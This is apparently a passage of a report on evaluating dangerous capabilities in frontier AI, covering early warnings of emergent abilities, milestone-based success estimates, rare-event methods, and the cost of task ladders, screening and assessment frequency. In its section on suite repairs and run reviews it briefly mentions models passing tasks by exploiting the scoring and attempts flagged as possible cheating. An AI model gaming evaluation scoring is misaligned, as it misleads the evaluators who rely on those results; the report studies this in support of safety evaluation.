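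The internal signal appeared a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of training, and runs that showed the signal earlier also developed induction earlier, in almost exactly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.977). A rule based on the model's overall prediction error ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. The gradual early improvement in the model's copying behaviour had no relation to the timing (a correlation of −0.03). This is discouraging for tiers based on behaviour, because slow progress on the lower part of the scale did not predict when the steep part would begin.

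Howe then fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new runs. The rule's forecast interval contained the true time in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs with a different language.

The rule failed when Howe designed a language in which the precursor was useful for its own sake, giving a false alarm in all ten runs where induction was impossible. Requiring the internal signal and early copying behaviour at the same time removed the false alarms and gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice. Across 33 blocked runs, the appropriate version of the rule never gave a false alarm. At 95% confidence, however, the true rate could still be as high as 9%, and showing that it is below 5% would take 59 runs without a false alarm.

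Howe lists four obstacles to using the method on frontier models:

- Induction has a known precursor inside the model, and most dangerous abilities do not.
- Developers train each frontier model once and have no matching runs in which the ability is blocked, so they can't measure false alarms.
- Changes in training can break the calibration. In earlier experiments on simpler tasks, the monitors with the best control of false alarms lost their lead when Howe altered the training method.
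- The alarm came at about 84% of the time to emergence across 80 runs, but nobody knows why, or whether the fraction depends on the ability or the type of model.

The third obstacle would apply when a developer switches to reasoning training, which is also when it most needs a warning. Even if the 84% held, an ability that appeared on day 60 of a training run would come with about nine days' notice, and closer tests can take longer than that.

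Three families of public models also showed the precursor before induction, but they contain too few comparable runs to test the timing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, warns that nearly all evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective, because researchers study the finished mechanism and look back through saved versions of the model. Howe avoided this problem by making predictions in advance, but the tests cover one ability in very small models, and no third party held the predictions.

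The survey also describes a way to predict the abilities of larger models from smaller ones. Fine-tuning on a task can bring out an ability in models too weak to show it otherwise. By measuring how this effect grows with the amount of fine-tuning data, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2024) could predict from small models whether an ability would appear in models with up to four times the training compute. Anthropic's policy formerly allowed fourfold growth between assessments, but a forecast would have to reach further to cover the old 6x buffer.

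### Whether abrupt gains are real

Researchers disagree about how often abilities appear abruptly. Wei and colleagues (2022) called abilities *emergent* if models perform at chance on them until a certain scale and then, according to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), well above chance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if a benchmark counts an answer as right only when an underlying score passes a threshold, a smooth rise in the score can produce a sharp rise in the pass rate.

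Small gains compound here as they do in the 32-step network attack. If an answer has ten independent parts and all must be correct, raising accuracy per part from 50% to 80%, 90% and then 95% raises the pass rate from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and then 60%. Someone who tracks only the pass rate would see it jump from near zero and miss the steady improvement in accuracy per part.

Later work has shown that scoring can't explain every sudden jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored saved versions of models on two multiple-choice exams, using the probability that the model gave to the right answer and a related continuous measure, the Brier score. Performance still rose above chance only once the model's prediction error in training fell below a certain point. The Brier score improved before that point but was still no better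 than guessing. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of the text small models produce, such as word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported jumps, because researchers also find sharp transitions in continuous measures and inside models during single training runs. It adds that gradual changes in many parts can produce a sharp change in the whole. Researchers do not yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in the mechanism.

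An attack that needs ten correct steps fails if only nine are correct, so a jump in the pass rate can be a real jump in danger even if it is an artefact of scoring. Whether it is an artefact still matters, because that determines whether evaluators could have seen the jump coming. If the underlying score rises smoothly, a continuous measure gives warning when the pass rate does not. But if performance stays at chance on every available measure until the jump, finer scoring won't help.

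Some jumps in performance have nothing to do with scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. That gain came from better elicitation, so a smooth trend across model sizes would not have predicted it. The report says researchers can't yet tell whether new prediction methods will make such gains easier to forecast.

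### Milestones within a task

Partial credit extends continuous scoring to tasks that an agent carries out in many steps. Evaluators split the dangerous task into stages and measure how far a model gets, as AISI did by counting the steps models completed in its 32-step network attack. The stages are part of the dangerous task itself, so completing them is more likely to be necessary for it than passing a separate precursor test.

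Google DeepMind's 2024 evaluations used stages to estimate the chance of completing the whole task. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, explain the method. Evaluators divide the task into milestones that a model must pass in order. They start the model at each one with the earlier work already done and record how often it succeeds. The estimate for the whole task is the product

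P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given Mₙ₋₁).

A model that passes each of four milestones 30% of the time completes the whole task 0.8% of the time, so evaluators would need about 123 complete attempts, on average, to see one success. With 400 complete attempts, the typical error in the estimated success rate would be 55% of the true value. With 100 attempts at each milestone instead, it would be 31%, and each attempt would be shorter. Starting from prepared states also tests stages that a model can't yet reach alone. That would have helped with AISI's Cooling Tower range, where a model got stuck before the industrial stages.

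In one of Google DeepMind's tasks, two Gemini 1.0 models had to implement a research paper in four milestones, and each failed all ten attempts at every milestone. According to Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Google DeepMind reported an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one complete attempt would succeed. The same statistical method would give a limit of about 9% for 40 failed complete attempts. The milestone limit is more than 200 times lower because it assumes that the milestones are necessary and independent.

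### How accurate the estimates were

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks that models could sometimes complete, to compare the estimates with real success rates. The tasks, such as debugging a program or following a trail of puzzles through files, had two to eight milestones each. GPT-4o attempted most of the harder tasks and GPT-3.5 the rest. The researchers ran 100 complete attempts at each task and 100 attempts at each milestone.

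The method did well when an attempt counted as a success only if the model passed every milestone in order, with just one of the ten real rates falling outside the 97.5% interval. When only the final answer mattered, as it usually would in practice, seven of the ten fell outside it. The table shows some of the results, including those of a second method, expert best-of-N.

| Task | Real success rate (final answer) | Milestone estimate | Milestone upper limit | Expert best-of-N estimate |
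|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and run a script | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 29% | 24.8% | 32.8% | 1.7% |
| Puzzle trail through files | 79% | 39.2% | 47.7% | 0.4% |
| Quantities of freon | 91% | 55.6% | 64.9% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 0.4% |

All ten milestone estimates were too low. Models sometimes reached the right answer by another route or in a different order, and the product includes only the route the evaluators planned. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which favour the method, and they expect larger errors in complex work such as fixing a large codebase, where a model could start in several places.

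In the terms used for the buffer, the median shortfall was about 0.6 logits, which is 0.3 doublings on the steep curve used earlier and 1.4 on the shallow one. In four of the ten tasks it was at least 1.7 logits, which is about 0.9 doublings on the steep curve and 4 on the shallow one. The whole shortfall would belong in e, the allowance for understated capability. The method was designed for tasks with low success rates, and only one of the ten had one. The estimate for that task was too low by a factor of about 30, although the real rate was measured from three successes in 100 attempts.

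Because these errors all make milestone estimates too low, a high estimate is a good reason to raise the alarm, but a low one is weak evidence of safety.

The second method handles tasks that a model can't complete even in stages. At each step the model proposes several continuations, ranked by how likely the model was to produce them, and a human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. Choosing the continuation at rank i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even choosing the first continuation halves the estimate, so ten trivial steps reduce it to about 1 in 1,000. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were always too low and had little relation to the real success rates. For the doubling exercise, which models completed 96% of the time, the estimate was 0.4%. They consider the method unreliable for safety decisions and show that no conversion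 formula could fix it, because adding trivial steps to an easy task can give it the same score as a hard one.

### Later improvements

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues improve the statistics behind milestones but do not repeat the comparison with real agents. They examine what a record of failures shows about an attacker who tries many times, which depends on how much progress the attacker loses with each failure. They reanalyse the 40 failures on the paper-implementation task to find how many milestone attempts a model could make while its chance of completing the task stayed at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The result is 185 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the start, and 10 if the model keeps its progress. An intruder who keeps a foothold in a network after a failed step is closer to the second case.

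Their guarantee holds only if a model's chance of passing a milestone in real use is never higher than in the test, whatever has happened before. They don't test this assumption, and they show how it can fail when attempts share a hidden cause. Suppose 10% of attackers have a setup that passes every milestone and the rest have one that passes none. Separate tests of two milestones would each show a 10% success rate, and multiplying them gives 1%, but the real chance of passing both is 10%. The agreement that Nguyen and Fithian found between repeated runs suggests that such hidden causes may be common.

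Højmark and colleagues recommended using methods from the statistics of rare events, and several researchers have since done so for language models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses importance sampling. Evaluators sample from an altered model that produces the harmful output more often, then weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An output that is 1,000 times more likely under the altered model gets a weight of 1/1,000. Expert best-of-N had no correct weight of this kind.

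*SCARCE* (2026) adapts subset simulation, which is closely related to the milestone method and breaks a rare event into a series of more likely ones. Subset simulation needs a score for how close an output is to the event. No natural score exists for violations of a model's safety rules, so *SCARCE* learns one from data. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar technique for events that depend on a single token.

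Evaluators can also use a small sample of queries to estimate how a model will behave at the scale at which people use it. Jones and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, found that the highest probabilities of a harmful response in a sample grow predictably as the number of queries rises. This let them forecast risks, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, at up to 1,000 times the number of queries they had tested.

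These newer methods estimate how often a model gives a particular kind of response. Long agent tasks add the problem Højmark and colleagues identified, that evaluators don't know all the routes to success.

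## What finer tiers and more frequent assessments cost

Evaluators pay once to write a task and time people doing it, but they pay to run it again for every model. Adding tiers mostly raises the first cost, and assessing models more often raises the second. METR has published the most complete figures for both.

### What a suite of tasks takes to build

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks it expected to take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, one fewer than before the expansion, and used estimates for the rest. Only 5 tasks in the suite take sixteen hours or more.

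A *human baseline* is a timed attempt at a task by a skilled person. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' relevant experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and averages the times of those who succeed. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that the still-incomplete baselines for two of METR's task collections took several researcher-years of work. They expect the difficulty of writing and timing tasks to grow exponentially.

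Few long tasks have baselines, probably in part because finding specialists who will spend days on a test, and staff to supervise them, is harder than paying them. According to The Decoder, METR assumed $150 an hour for skilled labour in a study of AI costs. At that rate, timing three people on each of the 26 unmeasured long tasks for the minimum of eight hours would take 624 hours and cost about $94,000. The real cost would be higher, since some tasks are much longer and some people would fail. But in a 2024 example protocol, METR aimed for an evaluation that a small team could complete in about a month for a few million dollars. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised.

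A suite also needs repairs. While adding 73 tasks, METR removed 15 of the original 170 and changed the definition or time estimate of another 53, about 40% in total. Some of these tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, and others let a model pass by exploiting the scoring. METR then re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available. In return, the upper limit of its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 2.1 doublings above the estimate to 1.2.

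The missing baselines seem to matter more for the length of time horizons than for their doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to include the uncertainty in human times, which widened the intervals for time horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but the reanalysis could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which might change the doubling time.

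So thin baselines do little harm to an estimate of how fast models are improving, which a developer needs to forecast J. They do more harm when a threshold comes from outside the ladder. For example, if the threshold comes from a threat model in which an attack takes a skilled person 32 hours, an error of 1.2 doublings in the ladder's task times uses up 40% of a three-doubling buffer. If the warning level and the threshold are both groups of tasks on the same ladder, a uniform error doesn't change the distance between them.

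The commenter suggests a cheaper way to estimate task length, which is to have AI models judge difficulty after calibrating them on tasks with known human times. Another is to use an existing record of human work. METR's cost study did this with the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors made training a small language model 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR interviewed two contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% of speedup, though METR calls the figure very uncertain. This approach produces a finely graded scale without new baselines, but only where such a record already exists. METR's trial of AI-designed evaluations suggests that evaluators can't yet rely on AI to write the tasks.

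Time may be a tighter limit than money. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, expected to spend $0.2 million to $5 million per project on benchmarks and related research, over six months to two years. If time horizons double every four months, they will double 1.5 to 6 times during such a project. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR has to build new tasks because most of those behind its original estimates took contractors eight hours or less. Delay makes the results worse, since METR (2026) finds its estimates becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as the suite runs out of hard tasks.

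### A worked example of height and fineness

As an illustration, suppose a ladder runs from 1-hour to 64-hour tasks, with ten tasks in each tier and three human baselines for each task. The table shows the baseline hours for three spacings, the pay at $150 an hour, and the total if every task also takes 40 hours of writing, checking and safety review.

| Spacing | Tiers (hours) | Baseline hours | Hours in the top tier | Baseline pay | Total hours with 40 hours of other work per task |
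|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8x | 1, 8, 64 | 2,190 | 1,920 | $328,500 | 3,390 |
| 4x | 1, 4, 16, 64 | 2,550 | 1,920 | $382,500 | 4,150 |
| 2x | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 3,810 | 1,920 | $571,500 | 6,610 |

The top tier takes 1,920 baseline hours on every ladder. Going from three tiers to seven adds 1,620 hours, which is less than the top tier alone. Adding a tier of 128-hour tasks would take 3,840 hours, more than the whole seven-tier ladder. When tasks in each tier are twice as long as those in the tier below, all the lower tiers together take less time than the top one. Adding a longer top tier therefore takes more time than adding tiers in between, at least down to a spacing of one doubling. Spacing the tiers half a doubling apart would raise the total to about 6,480 hours.

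The ladders in the table also differ in their number of tasks, and precision depends mainly on the number of tasks per doubling. If each ladder had 70 tasks spread evenly over its tiers, their order by baseline hours would reverse. The 8x ladder would need about 5,110 hours, the 4x ladder 4,460 and the 2x ladder 3,810, because a coarser ladder has a larger share of its tasks at 64 hours. The coarser ladder would also measure models near the top more precisely, so an evaluator who cares only about that region might still prefer it.

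The result that a higher top tier costs more than finer spacing depends on baselines being the main expense. Writing a task, checking its scoring and reviewing its safety may cost about the same whether the task takes a person one hour or 64. If this other work took more than 10 hours per task, the four extra tiers on the 2x ladder would cost more than the top tier. Adding a 128-hour tier would cost more than adding those four tiers as long as the other work took less than 74 hours per task.

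Biological tests could easily exceed those figures. The Frontier Model Forum says realistic simulations require, among other things, safe stand-ins for harmful steps, careful selection of participants and containment of dangerous outputs. An easy tier may need most of these too. Harder cyber tasks probably cost more to write. The hardest level in METR's 2024 protocol includes writing a worm that turns a whole network into a botnet. Testing this requires a network to attack, like the one AISI took five months to build.

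Failed baseline attempts also add to the hours needed for long tasks. If half the people who try a 64-hour task give up near the end, getting three successful timings takes about six attempts, and the top tier takes almost 3,840 hours instead of 1,920.

### What each assessment costs

The cost of running a ladder depends on how much a model may spend on each attempt. METR's 2024 protocol sets the computing budget for a task at no less than twice the cost of a person's labour on it. At $150 an hour, a 64-hour task would have a budget of at least $19,200 per attempt. If a model made six attempts at every task, as in METR's current procedure, and used the full minimum budget each time, the seven-tier ladder would cost about $2.3 million and the three-tier one $1.3 million.

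Most models would cost far less to run. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what humans would cost, and that this share has not risen as models have improved. At 3%, six attempts at every task on the seven-tier ladder would cost about $34,000, and the runs would take about 17 assessments to cost as much as the baselines had.

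But an evaluator has to test models on tasks beyond those they handle easily, where costs rise steeply. Toby Ord, a philosopher who analysed METR's cost data, estimated that GPT-5 costs about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per hour of human work at its full time horizon of an hour and a half. At $120 an hour, the seven-tier ladder would cost about $914,000 per assessment, more than its baselines would. Estimates based on successful work at a model's own level are therefore a poor guide to an evaluation budget.

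Evaluations cost the most when a model is near a threshold. Under METR's protocol, an evaluator who wants 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold must repeat all the tasks until the confidence interval falls below it, with a correction for stopping early, or else treat the model as above it. A model far below the threshold may need only one round. Repeated runs of the same task tend to agree, so a close case could use up a large budget and remain unresolved. In that case, the money would be better spent on new tasks.

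Staff time doesn't fall when tokens get cheaper. The roughly 1,000 runs in one of METR's time-horizon evaluations should take about a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR's staff first get access to the model, choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. During the main runs, they often have to restart after a fault in the infrastructure or in a task. Then several people review the attempts that software or a colleague flagged as possible cheating.

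Extra tiers add runs to launch and transcripts to read, but the setup stays the same. More frequent assessments repeat the setup as well as the runs and the reading. A team that needs two weeks per model and tests one model from each of four developers every three months would spend 32 weeks a year on assessments, or 16 if it tested every six months. Anthropic cited the same pressure on its teams when it lengthened its interval from three months to six.

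A deeper assessment may not fit into a short interval between tests. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Four such assessments a year would occupy a team for 44 weeks. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow by about 0.6 doublings during each assessment.

### Screening before the full tests

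A screen that takes little work, such as an automated comparison with an older model, lets developers skip the full assessment for most models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first results are close to an area of concern. Many also decide in advance that a certain performance gain or length of time will trigger a fuller assessment, however far the model seems to be from a threshold.

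Suppose a screen takes two working days, a full assessment takes ten, and one model in four goes on to the full version. The average is then 4.5 days per model, so the same staff could test models more than twice as often. Screening is most useful when the full test can't be run often. The Forum considers controlled trials with human participants too expensive to run on every model, and suggests running them periodically and applying the results to comparable models.

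If the screen wrongly clears one in ten of the models that needed a full assessment, even a perfect full assessment will miss that tenth. Screens rely on general benchmark scores rising along with dangerous abilities. The Forum expects this to become less reliable near a threshold, where a small gain on a benchmark could be a meaningful step towards danger. Open Philanthropy listed the question of how well simple measures predict complex abilities as one it wanted to fund research on.

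Screens also go out of date, because a screen saves no work once it flags every new frontier model. METR's 2024 protocol offered a very conservative clearance level of one hour on the protocol's own scale. If a model scored below that, METR thought that keeping it, deploying it or scaling it up by as much as 4x in effective compute was unlikely to bring more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. By early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached about an hour on METR's later time horizons, which use a slightly different scale.

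### Starting near the expected level

Evaluators can also skip tiers, as adaptive exams do when they choose each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. If running cost is proportional to task length, the large savings come from dropping the hardest tiers. For a model expected to manage 4-hour tasks, dropping the 32- and 64-hour tiers from the seven-tier ladder would save 76% of the running cost. For a model expected to have a 16-hour horizon, dropping the 1-, 2- and 4-hour tiers would save only about 6%.

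Skipping the hardest levels and counting them as failures is safe only if success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer. METR's protocol uses levels 4x apart. It averages a model's success rate within each level, adds the averages together and converts the sum to hours. In one invented example, a model passes half the tasks of 1 to 4 hours, a tenth of those of 4 to 16 hours and nothing longer. It scores 1.7 hours with or without the two hardest levels. In another, a model's success rate declines slowly, and it still passes 30% of week-long tasks and 20% of month-long ones. It scores 2.8 hours, but skipping those two levels would halve its score to 1.4 hours.

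The easy tiers are still worth keeping because, under METR's protocol, evaluators should check that success approaches 100% as tasks get easier. Any other pattern may mean a broken task or a poor scaffold. A few short tasks are enough for this check and cost very little. Adaptive starts also don't reduce the cost of building the ladder, since evaluators need every tier ready before they know a model's level.

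### Testing during training

Testing saved versions of a model during training divides one large jump into several smaller ones. It can also catch dangers that arise before release. The Frontier Model Forum says early results may let a developer prepare safeguards sooner and do less testing at the end. Some developers are building dashboards that track simple measures throughout a training run.

Testing during training may make J smaller, but it may also make e larger, because tests of half-trained models understate what the finished model will be able to do. Suppose checkpoints cut J, the largest jump, from two doublings to one but raise e, the allowance for understated capability, from 0.5 doublings to 1.5. A developer then needs a buffer 2.5 doublings wide to guarantee one assessment inside it, with or without checkpoints. To guarantee two, it needs 3.5 doublings with checkpoints and 4.5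 without. With these numbers, checkpoints help only if the developer wants at least two warnings, and each checkpoint adds the work of another assessment.

A developer could test a late checkpoint thoroughly and then use automated measures to confirm that the finished model isn't very different from it. The Forum reports that some developers are exploring this, but the techniques aren't yet reliable.

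### A wider buffer

Moving the warning level down requires almost no additional tasks. In the worked example, a tier of 4-hour tasks takes 120 baseline hours and a tier of 1-hour tasks takes 30. The wider buffer also allows for a larger jump, whatever its cause, as long as the lower tier gives any warning.

A wider buffer can keep a developer under stronger safeguards for longer. At one doubling every four months, a model line would take 12 months to cross a three-doubling buffer and 20 months to cross a five-doubling one. If the warning level requires full protection, the wider buffer adds eight months of expense for the developer and restrictions on users while the models are still below the danger threshold. This period is even longer if the threshold turns out to be higher than expected.

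An early alarm is easier to accept when the response to it is milder. The Forum describes developers who adopt safeguards strong enough for any plausible test result and continue the detailed assessment alongside a limited release. METR's protocol similarly recommends very conservative thresholds for its first evaluation, because a developer whose model reaches one would often pause and build better tests before adding protection it might not need.

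METR also recognized that a developer writing new tests after a model has triggered the old ones is under pressure to write tests the model will fail, and has plenty of opportunity to do so. METR's remedy is to have independent experts and, where possible, the public scrutinize the new tests. This also takes staff and time, and the developer would need to arrange it before a model triggers the old tests, because waiting for reviewers would prolong an expensive pause.
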